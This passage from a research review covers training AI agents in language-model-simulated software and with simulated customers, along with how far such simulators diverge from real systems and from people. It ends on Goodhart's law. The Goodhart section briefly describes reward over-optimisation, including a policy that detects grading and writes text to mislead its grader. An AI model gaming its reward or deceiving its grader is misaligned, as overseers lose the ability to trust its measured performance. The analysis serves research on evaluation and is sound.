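| DreamGym, then benchmark software | 5,000 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 9.7 |

The paper's description of DreamGym as on a par with real training is fair for WebShop but generous for ALFWorld. Chen and colleagues trained three policies with both GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm. In all six ALFWorld comparisons, the policy trained in simulation scored 2.1 to 8.8 points lower than the one trained in the real environment. Adding 5,000 real transitions at the end put the policy ahead of full real training in nine of the twelve comparisons across the two benchmarks.

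The zero in the table leaves out the recordings used to build the experience model: 3,600 rollouts for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. The paper reports about ten steps per rollout, which gives roughly 36,000 to 52,000 real transitions per benchmark. DreamGym therefore needed about half as much real data as ordinary training. That saving is still useful because the recordings can be old and can come from other agents. The data was also much more useful for building a simulator than for direct imitation. A policy trained to copy 20,000 recorded transitions scored only 35.1 on WebShop. Some of that difference may come from the stronger model's explanations, which the imitating policy did not have.

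On WebArena, GRPO training in DreamGym gave success rates of 9.1 to 13.3% across the three policies, compared with 6.1 to 7.3% for training on the real sites. (The paper's text mentions success rates above 30%, but no WebArena result in its table exceeds 14.5%.) The test had 165 tasks, so the Llama-3.1-8B policy solved 15 tasks after training in DreamGym and 10 after training on the real sites, a difference that could easily be luck. But DreamGym did better in all six WebArena comparisons, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

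A better explanation is that the real-environment baseline was weak. Chen and colleagues could keep only four WebArena servers running, which limited them to four rollouts at once, and they had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some rollouts did not run properly, and WebArena's own grader misjudged some tasks. The result is good evidence that a simulator is easier to train in than software that is hard to run, but much weaker evidence that training on simulated pages works as well as training on real ones would with hundreds of working servers.

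Each part of DreamGym seems to contribute. Without written reasoning in the experience model, the WebShop score fell from 63.9 to 55.8. It fell to 57.3 without the task generator and to 59.2 without the replay buffer. On WebArena, the same removals lowered the score from 13.3 to 7.3, 7.3 and 9.7, or from 22 tasks to 12, 12 and 16. Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 100 simulated rollouts. Removing the history made the pages less consistent with one another, and removing the reasoning led to more invented facts. A judge like this is much less likely to notice a coherent page that is wrong than a page that contradicts an earlier one.

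### Simulated office tools, screens and search engines

DreamGym's experience model is trained on recordings of the software it imitates. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, tried to do without this training. Their system, Simia, prompts OpenAI's o4-mini with the tool specifications, the reply format, the history and one example rollout, and o4-mini makes up the software's replies. When an agent looked up a customer who was not in the example, o4-mini invented a date of birth and a credit card. At the end, o4-mini also decides whether the agent succeeded.

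They tested this on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from simulated rollouts, trained it further on tasks that needed one application, and tested it in the real OfficeBench software on tasks that needed two or three.

| Further training | Two applications | Three applications |
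|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 27.3 |
| Reinforcement learning in OfficeBench | 60.8 | 28.6 |
| Reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7 | 34.5 |

Li and colleagues suggest that training in the simulator worked better because of its error messages. When a calendar entry failed, the real software returned a short, fixed message, while the simulator's message included the reason, an overlap with a lunch break. The agent could then correct the time and earn the reward. They support this with a single case, but it fits how GRPO works, since GRPO gets a training signal from a group in which some rollouts recover but not from one in which all fail. If this explanation is right, the simulator was better for training because it was less faithful to the real software. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, reinforcement learning in the simulator added only about 2 to 3 points, and Li and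 colleagues did not compare it with training in the real environment, which also requires a simulated customer.

*LLMs as Scalable, General-Purpose Simulators For Evolving Digital Agent Training* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes UI-Simulator, a system that generates web pages and phone screens. GPT-4o-mini summarises the next screen in a phrase, drafts its content as free-form text, then converts the draft into a structured list of elements with positions. Ordinary rules handle actions with fixed results, such as scrolling. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini explores the screens, and the agent learns by imitating its actions. There is no reward, so this is not reinforcement learning, but it does test whether simulated screens are useful for training.

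On WebArena's full set of 812 tasks, this training raised a Llama-3-8B agent from 2.3% to 6.3%. A similar number of rollouts collected on the real WebArena sites raised it only to 4.3%. Wang and colleagues found that the real sites often limited what the explorer could do. Searches for products that the shop did not stock came back empty, pages behind a login were out of reach, and the few test accounts all had similar settings. The simulator had none of these problems, which makes it convenient for collecting demonstrations. But agents in real use will meet empty searches and login pages, and a simulator that always finds the product gives them no practice in handling a failed search.

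A search engine is easier to simulate. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering agents with a language model in place of Google. They first fine-tuned this model on real search results so that its documents would resemble Google's. For each query, the model writes five short documents. Its prompt contains the agent's question and the correct answer, so the model doesn't need to have learned the facts in training. The prompt also contains an instruction to write either "useful" or "noisy" documents.

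The share of noisy documents rises during training. If training starts with noise probability *p*ₛ and ends with *p*ₑ, the probability at step *i* of *m* is

*p*ᵢ = *p*ₛ + (*p*ₑ − *p*ₛ) × (4^(*i*/*m*) − 1)/3

Halfway through training, the noise has risen by only a third of its total increase, so the agent learns the basic routine before the results become unreliable.

Sun and colleagues tested every agent with live Google results on seven question-answering datasets. Agents trained with a 7-billion-parameter simulator matched those trained with the real search engine, and agents trained with a 14-billion-parameter simulator did better. This is the most convincing test of the group because it used a real service. WebShop, WebArena and OfficeBench are imitations run by ordinary code. A good score there shows that a policy trained in a language model's imitation can work in a programmer's imitation,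 but not whether it would work in a real shop or office.

The reward in ZeroSearch also does not depend on the simulator. It measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the known correct one, so a bad document can mislead the agent but cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. In DreamGym and Simia, the model that simulates the environment also gives the reward. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) replaces running research code with a language model's prediction of the outcome, and GRPO then compares rollouts by their predicted scores. The paper acknowledges that the policy therefore maximises the predicted score, which can differ from the score the code would really get.

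*GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator that writes new tasks and the means of checking them, rather than predicting next states. The simulator's own reward for a batch of tasks is exp(−β(*p* − 0.5)²), where *p* is the batch's pass rate and β sets how sharply the reward falls as *p* moves away from 50%. During training, the agent's success rate on the generated tasks rose from 14% and settled between about 40% and 60%, while the tasks came to require longer answers.

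Guo and colleagues justify the 50% target by proving that the typical size of an update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), but their proof is for a simpler algorithm than the GRPO they use. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage equal to 1 in every group with both passes and failures, whatever the pass rate. A 50% pass rate helps GRPO because groups are hardly ever all passes or all failures.

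A 7-billion-parameter agent still improved from 7.0 to 41.8 on a function-calling benchmark and from 14.2 to 54.5 on ALFWorld. On a validation set, GenEnv scored 0.458, while training on 3.3 times as much synthetic data, written in advance by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.438. But Guo and colleagues scored each step of the ALFWorld tasks separately, so the ALFWorld result can't be compared with DreamGym's and doesn't show that the agent could finish a whole chore.

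The systems differ in what the language model writes and in how much depends on it.

| System | What the model writes | What decides the agent's reward | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamGym | Next states | The simulator | WebShop, ALFWorld, WebArena |
| Simia | Tool replies and error messages | The simulator | OfficeBench, τ²-Bench |
| UI-Simulator | Web and phone screens | No reward; the agent imitates | WebArena, AndroidWorld |
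| ZeroSearch | Search results | Overlap with the known answer | Google Search |
| GenEnv | Tasks and their checks | Match with a reference answer or action | Five benchmarks |

### How often the simulated state is wrong

None of these experiments measured how accurate the simulators were. EnvSimBench measured accuracy, but for general-purpose models rather than these systems. Liu and colleagues had an agent make calls in small software environments, such as a fund manager's records or a login system, and recorded the stored data before and after each call. They chose 400 calls from 167 environments and asked the seven models to list what each call would change.

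On the 300 calls that changed something, accuracy ranged from 23% for the best model to 10% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The near-perfect accuracy on the other 100 calls is weak evidence of skill, because a model gets those right by listing no changes, and many models also listed no changes on calls that should have altered five or more fields.

This benchmark has only four to six calls for each of 9, 11 and 12 changes, so a single answer can move the score for one of those groups by 17 to 25 points. Liu and colleagues therefore built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. The ranges below are for the same seven models.

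| Fields or records changed | Share of new states exactly right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Accuracy does not fall steadily as the number of changes grows. In the original set, nearly all the many-change calls that models got right were repetitive, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar. Changes that each need separate reasoning are much harder. For example, verifying a one-time password altered five fields in three places, including the time of verification. None of the seven models got all five right, and GPT-5.4 listed no changes.

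Unpredictable values such as clock times appear in 23 to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they cannot account for most of these failures. GPT-5.4 got 48 of 250 such calls right, or 19%. Counting every failure that involved an unpredictable value as correct would raise its score only to about 42%.

The lack of step-by-step reasoning in the main results doesn't explain much either. With reasoning switched on, the models got 19 to 25% of the state-changing calls right. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, but GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. Training helped a little more. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 6,230 examples from other environments reached 27%, ahead of all seven large models, but it too got almost nothing right at five changes. Stronger models have come out since and may score higher.

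The test is also easier in one respect than simulation during training, because Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct data before every call. DreamGym's experience model has to work out the current state from a history that contains its own earlier errors.

### Correct replies that hide wrong states

The most harmful error is a believable reply paired with an incorrect state. In the larger set, on 100 calls with three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the tool's reply correctly every time but never got the new state right.

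Suppose an agent cancels a booking, and the simulated tool replies "Booking cancelled" but leaves the booking in the data. If the grader inspects the data, the rollout fails, and training makes a correct cancellation less likely. If the grader reads only the conversation, the rollout passes, but a rollout in which the agent cancelled the wrong booking might also pass if the simulator gave the same reply. In either case, a filter for strange replies would miss the simulator's error because the reply looks normal. If the reply had been garbled, the developer could have discarded the rollout. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, which often wrote replies in the wrong format, may be safer simulators than models with better replies, because a program that checks replies would catch more of their mistakes.

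A false state can also make a whole rollout look successful when it would fail in the real environment. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) tested this by replaying agents' actions from a simulator in the real environment. Agents succeeded more often in a simulator that was simply a prompted language model than in the paper's own, more careful simulator, but substantially fewer of their action sequences worked when replayed. Judging the two simulators by agents' success inside them would therefore have favored the worse one. The prompted model would let an impossible action succeed and keep later states consistent with it, so the agent reached its goal in a situation that could not have arisen. The more careful simulator treated the impossible action as having no effect, so the agent had to find another way.

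A model can also make the opposite error and reject a valid call. In one EnvSimBench case, a call should have added three valid wildlife sightings to a database. Three models, including GPT-5.4, rejected them for having "invalid" latitudes such as 38.75, which is an ordinary latitude. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates entered within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. The source code contained neither rule. An agent trained on such replies could learn to avoid a call that works.

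### Why training can succeed despite these errors

DreamGym's policies did well on WebShop and EnvSimBench's models did badly on databases, but these results are compatible. EnvSimBench tests whether a model can reproduce one exact result, and a policy learning to shop needs much less. After a search for running shoes, the policy could learn to compare sizes and prices with the instruction equally well from thousands of different result pages, nearly all of which an exact-match test would mark wrong. There is also far less to get wrong in DreamGym's plain lists of page elements than in a set of linked database records.

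*Qwen-AgentWorld* separates *stateless* environments, such as search, from *stateful* ones, such as a terminal, where every command can change what later commands do. One search query normally does not change the results of the next. A simulated search engine therefore has no hidden data to corrupt, which probably helps explain why Sun and colleagues could train useful agents with even a 3-billion-parameter simulator.

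Short tasks help too. DreamGym's rollouts often have about ten steps, so errors in the state have little time to build up.

The reward in DreamGym depends only on whether the agent completed the task, so a simulator error along the way does no harm if the final reward is still right. GRPO adds some protection, because it compares rollouts on the same task. If the simulator makes a task slightly too easy for every rollout, all the rewards rise together and the advantages hardly change. But an error that favours some actions over others, such as accepting a misspelt command, reinforces bad behaviour.

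A final stage of training on real software can correct some of these habits. The 5,000 real transitions that raised the WebShop score from 63.9 to 75.0 are only about 500 rollouts. The gain may come partly from correcting errors learned from the simulator and partly from more training. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include a policy trained on 5,000 real transitions alone, a comparison that would help show how much the simulated training contributed.

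The policies in the reinforcement-learning experiments were also small, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and still lacked many basic skills. In Simia, the simulator was a much stronger model than the agent. A leading model can already use a shop or a calendar, and the skills it still lacks are more likely to depend on details that simulators get wrong. None of these experiments tested whether a leading model can learn from a simulator no stronger than itself.

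The missing experiment would measure both a simulator's step-by-step accuracy and the real performance of a policy trained in it. Liu and colleagues did not train an agent in their simulators, and Chen and colleagues did not check their simulator's states against the real software. *GlobeBench* (2026), a newer benchmark of text simulators, cites a study that comes closer. That study found that a simulator's usefulness to agents depends on how much behaviour its data covers and on how complex the environment is. Consistent with that finding, a language model looks like a good choice for simulating search and simple shopping, where many answers are acceptable and little has to be remembered. For bookings, accounts and code, it is safer to have ordinary software keep the records and the language model write only the parts that have no single right answer.

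## Can a language model stand in for the human user?

A customer-service agent gets most of the information it needs from the customer, who describes the problem, answers questions, changes their mind and decides when to stop. Training or testing the agent therefore requires someone to play the customer, and GRPO requires a group of conversations for every task. Developers usually use a second language model as the customer.

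A simulated customer, like simulated software, determines part of the transitions in the decision process, but it can't be checked against real code. A customer could reasonably answer the same question in many ways, so researchers have to compare simulated customers with groups of people.

### The simulated customer in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a widely used benchmark in which an agent with a set of tools and a policy document serves a customer played by a language model. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

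Each simulated customer receives a hidden instruction with a goal and often a persona. In an example from *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a customer named Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange two items, a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no suitable keyboard, Rossi wants to exchange only the thermostat. As part of the persona, Rossi is detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

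The agent and the simulated customer exchange only messages, so the agent never sees this instruction and the customer never sees the agent's tool calls, as systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench* explains. At the end, a program checks that the database matches the one outcome the benchmark marks as correct. The agent's messages must also contain any information the customer asked for, such as the total refund.

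The simulator therefore does not assign the reward, unlike the one in DreamGym. It can still cause the agent to fail. For example, if the simulated customer forgets to mention a thermostat they want to exchange, the agent cannot exchange it.

### 451 people and 31 simulators on the same tasks

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people in the United States play the customers in all 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered the full set, so each task has three human conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2.

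To compare them, Zhou and colleagues created the *User-Sim Index*, or USI, an average of six scores from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulator matches people in communication style, the information it gives, how it handles uncertainty, and how it reacts when things go wrong. Each is the average score of several features, such as the share of messages with a polite word. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*)/(*M* + *H*). GPT-4o used a polite word in 49.0% of its messages and people did in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. A feature still scores 67 when one value is twice the other, so a fairly high score can mean a large difference.

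ECE, the *expected calibration error*, compares the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people at each of five levels of task difficulty, then averages the absolute differences. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the agent match people's answers.

| Who played the customer | USI | Style | Information | Uncertainty | Reactions | Survey | ECE, in points |
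|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 92.7 | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 76.0 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.7 | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.5 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 17.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 62.0 | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 14.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.3 | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 8.1 |
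| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 19.2 |

Of the 31 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 simulated human users best and HumanLM-opinion worst, even though HumanLM-opinion is one of four that developers had fine-tuned specifically to imitate people. Outside the GPT family, a model's general ability predicted this poorly. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 13 points higher than the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

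Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote very unlike a customer, yet its calibration error was no larger than the error between one group of people and another. A model can be as difficult to serve as a real customer without sounding like one, and a developer who wants to predict an agent's success rate needs the difficulty to match.

Most general-purpose simulators were easier to serve than people. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with a simulator. One task, in which a customer returns an air purifier, shows how this can happen. The agent asked for a name and postcode, and for the order number if the customer had it. The human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and gave further details only when prompted. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered every part of the question in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns,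 while the person took eight. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

People also complained more than simulators, which tended to suggest something else. When the agent looked up the wrong booking, the human customer repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised and moved on to another request. The figures for reactions are rough, because Zhou and colleagues counted emotional or accusing words in every message without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake.

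The agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models as users than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. For example, UserLM-8B sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

Asking a simulator to act more like a person did not reliably help either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This was a single attempt, so a different prompt might work better.

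### What the ratings and the reward miss

Some training setups use the simulated user's opinion as the reward, so it matters whether that opinion resembles a person's. Zhou and colleagues had people fill in a survey after each conversation, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1 scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did, on a scale with a range of 2 points. Its rating of whether it would use the agent again was 0.83 points higher than people's, on a scale with a range of 4. It rated task success slightly lower than people did.

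The database check did no better at tracking what people thought. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same for both rewards.

Both the check and the customer can misjudge success. The check fails an acceptable solution if it differs from the expected one, and later audits found faulty tasks in this version of τ-bench. A customer may not notice that the agent chose the wrong thermostat. Correct refusals also complicate the comparison. One survey answer, listed as a kind of "no", is that policy ruled out the request and the agent explained this. When people chose that answer, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases.

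Even so, an agent trained on this reward would have little incentive to be pleasant or efficient, however realistic the simulated customer was.

### Different simulators and different speakers

Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 9-point spread is approximate because each figure averages three runs that varied by up to 3.5 points. Sonnet 4.5 may also have seen the benchmark in training. Still, a developer who changed the customer model between tests of two versions of an agent could easily mistake the effect of that change for an improvement in the agent.

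Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18, with the names and personas removed. To choose the 18, they ran every shop task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and took three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%.

With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulator's estimates were furthest off at two levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it never solved with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on tasks it solved 60% of the time with the simulator.

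The simulator also matched some groups better than others. The figures below are for participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in all four countries.

| Participants, from best match to worst | ECE, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
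| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The differences in success between countries were small enough to be chance, but the gap between the two American dialects was probably too large for that, even after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the study cannot fully separate dialect from other differences between the groups.

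Prompts changed how closely the simulator matched human users but did not remove the mismatch. A prompt giving the simulator an Indian name and home city improved its calibration for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent prompt for Kenya worsened its calibration for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

### Do simulators make agents look better or worse?

Zhou and colleagues found that simulators usually make the agent look better than it is, while Seshadri and colleagues found errors in both directions. On average, though, the simulated success rate in the second study was also too high, by about 5 points. It was 50% across the 18 tasks, because of how Seshadri and colleagues chose them, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

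The underestimate appears only when the tasks are sorted by difficulty, and the sorting produces some of it. Where the simulated success rate is 0%, the rate with people can only be the same or higher. Some of those tasks will also have reached 0% by bad luck. If the agent would solve a task 20% of the time over many runs, it still has a 33% chance of failing all five runs. The overestimate at the 60% level is better evidence of a real error, since the rate with people could have been higher or lower, but it comes from only three tasks.

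The agent solved 67.8% of the full set of shop tasks with GPT-4o as the customer, so the balanced sample has a larger share of hard tasks than the benchmark. The sample therefore gives more weight to the tasks where the simulator underestimated the agent's success. The two studies also used different agents, so the sizes of their errors are not directly comparable.

A simulated user can produce an accurate average success rate despite being wrong at individual difficulty levels, because the errors cancel out. Across all ages, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate, but the simulation was off by an average of 11.7 points across difficulty levels. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4%, so the simulation overestimated it by more than 10 points.

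Both studies may understate how well agents do with real customers. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people, compared with 40% with the simulator. A participant paid to play Yusuf Rossi can overlook a line of the instructions, but someone who really wants a new thermostat is unlikely to forget it. Some of the simulators' apparent advantage may therefore come from reading the instructions more carefully. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations that a judge model marked as poor role-playing, though this filter could also remove some realistically difficult customers.

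### Training against a simulated user

This evidence is all about evaluation. It shows that an agent's score depends on who plays the customer, but not what the agent learns from practising with a simulator. Making every conversation easier by the same amount would hardly affect GRPO. A greater danger is that some skills never earn a reward, as happens with handling timeouts when a simulator never produces them. If the simulated customer always gives the order number without being asked, a policy that would ask for a missing number scores no better than one that would guess it.

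Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the best direct test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with GRPO and varied only the simulated user between copies. The simplest simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a user. Other versions added opening messages from real users, or personas such as an impatient user. For the last simulator, they fine-tuned the same model on the human messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two judge models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

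They then tested the assistants in four ways. The first two tests used the basic role-player and a new simulator fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations that no assistant had encountered in training. The third used WildBench, a benchmark of difficult requests from real users, and counted how many checklist items each reply satisfied. In the fourth, 283 people each wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at every turn.

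| Simulated user in training | Score with the basic role-player | Score with the new human-trained simulator | WildBench items satisfied | Preferred by people to the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 61.1 | 51.1% | |
| Basic role-player | 88.5 | 73.0 | 53.6% | 50.6% |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 87.6 | 74.7 | 56.6% | not measured |
| Role-player with personas | 87.6 | 76.8 | 57.7% | not measured |
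| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 88.7 | 82.8 | 61.5% | 58.1% |

Training the assistant with the basic role-player raised its score with that role-player by 20 points, but people could not tell it apart from the untrained assistant. People chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. These gains are modest, but the 95% confidence intervals exclude 50%.

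The simulator is probably only part of the reason the 20 points disappeared. The assistant trained with the basic role-player also gained 12 points with the new human-trained simulator, but people still did not prefer it. Judge models awarded those points, so they may have rewarded qualities that the participants didn't value. Participants often found this assistant's writing stiff and full of bullet points.

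Suh and colleagues tried newer models with 14 and 32 billion parameters as role-players, but the assistants trained with them did not improve significantly. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters, however, raised the WildBench result from 61.5% to 64.8%. A larger model can learn more about how people write from human messages, whereas a more capable role-player mainly becomes more fluent.

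*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* also reports that tests with real people confirmed the gains from UserRL, a 2025 system that trained agents with simulated users on tasks such as travel planning and persuasion.

For customer service like that in τ-bench, the evidence from people covers evaluation but not training. *MUA-RL* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to agents that use tools while talking to a user, relies on τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, both of which simulate the customer. In τ²-bench, the customer can also use tools, for example to help fix a technical fault. Suh and colleagues ran tests with people only on writing tasks, and on WildBench their two main simulators gave similar results for maths and coding.

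Their recipe may not carry over to customer service, either. They modelled their fine-tuned simulator on UserLM, and UserLM-8B was one of the weaker models at playing the customer in τ-bench. A model trained on chat logs can learn to write vague follow-up requests, which give a writing assistant good practice. But to play a customer such as Yusuf Rossi, it must also remember an order and keep to a fixed goal.

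### Simulators trained on human conversations

Newer simulators combine human data with practice at staying in role. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator at Meta on 21.2 million examples of what people wrote next in a conversation. They added 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they sent their messages. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 habits of real users, such as withholding a preference or adding requirements late.

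On τ-bench, a simulator trained on human conversations had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 8.1 between groups of people. So this kind of simulator can reproduce how difficult real customers are to serve, even though the four fine-tuned models in the earlier study did not.

Phan and colleagues also report that a GPT-5.5 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people as customers and 82.4 to 84.4% of the time with leading models as customers. Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6% with people, but their agent was GPT-5.2. If the figure comes from that earlier study, part of the gap reflects a stronger agent, and simulated customers inflate the success rate by less than the gap suggests.

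They then trained agents with GRPO in several environments, using either GPT-5.5 or MIMESIS as the user, and tested them in eight environments with nine other simulators. The agents trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine, averaging 29.5 compared with 26.1 for those trained with GPT-5.5. This shows that the agents had not merely adapted to one simulator. But no people took part in the test, and the nine simulators could share patterns of behavior that people lack. In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, an assistant improved with every simulator it was tested with but still did not win people over.

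Other researchers have changed what the simulator learns to do. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators rewarded for replies that are hard to tell from the real user's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes a simulator that rates each reply from the assistant. Small assistants trained on these ratings did better on WildBench than assistants trained on an outside judge's scores. Such training can still work when the ratings are generous, as long as better replies get higher ratings than worse ones.

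Choosing a simulator by its realism score is risky because the scores miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) introduced ten faults into a simulator, such as changing the user's goal or telling the simulator to approve broken work. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none of them, and three other sets of measures detected five or six each. Their own set detected all ten, but they designed it with these faults in mind. The simulated users were building things like web apps and games, so the results may not hold for customer service.

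One of the faults made the simulated user leave before checking the work, yet it brought some statistics closer to those of real users. Without the fault, the simulator's conversations were longer than real users' conversations, so ending them early made their average length more realistic.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking of agents stays the same. A developer could check training in a similar way, by testing the agent with people before and after training, as Suh and colleagues did, to see whether the gain in simulation also appears with people.

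## What happens to true quality as an imperfect metric is optimised?

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, training an assistant with a basic simulated user raised its score by 20 points, but people liked it no better than before. This effect is usually called *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people put pressure on them to control something. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

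The saying covers several failures with different causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

- *Regressional*: every score contains some error, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors. If a reward model scores 100 replies, the top one is probably good, but the model has probably overrated it too.
- *Extremal*: the score tracks quality in the range where people checked it and stops tracking it further out. If longer answers were better in the training data, a reward model can learn that length is good, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data.
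- *Causal*: the score and the quality go together only because something else causes both. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.
- *Adversarial*: an agent with different goals exploits the metric. A policy that can tell when another model is grading it might write text meant to mislead the grader.

The two examples about length come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the founding experiment on this question. The four kinds often occur together but have different consequences. In its simplest form, regressional error alone makes training less useful than it looks but never makes the policy worse.

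### Independent noise

Suppose a reply has true value *X* and its score is *X* + *Z*, where the error *Z* is independent of *X*. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. The covariance of the true value and the score is then Var(*X*), because the error contributes nothing to it, and the variance of the score is Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*). For normal variables, the expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. So

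expected true value, given a score of *u* = *u* × Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*))

If the errors vary as much as the true values do, half of any gain in the score is a gain in true value. If both have a standard deviation of 1 and a developer keeps the highest-scoring of 100 replies, that reply will have an average score of 3.55 and an average true value of 1.77. With an error-free score, the average true value would be 2.51.

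Noise makes high-scoring replies worse on average than their scores suggest, but selecting for higher scores still helps. A reply with a score of 8 has an expected true value of 4, compared with 2 for a reply with a score of 4. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes's rule gives the correction, which is to multiply each score by the share expected to reflect true quality (here, one half). This removes the overestimate, but if all the scores are equally noisy, it doesn't change the ranking, so the developer still picks the same reply.

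If true quality falls as the score rises, something other than this kind of noise must be responsible.

### Errors that pull true quality down

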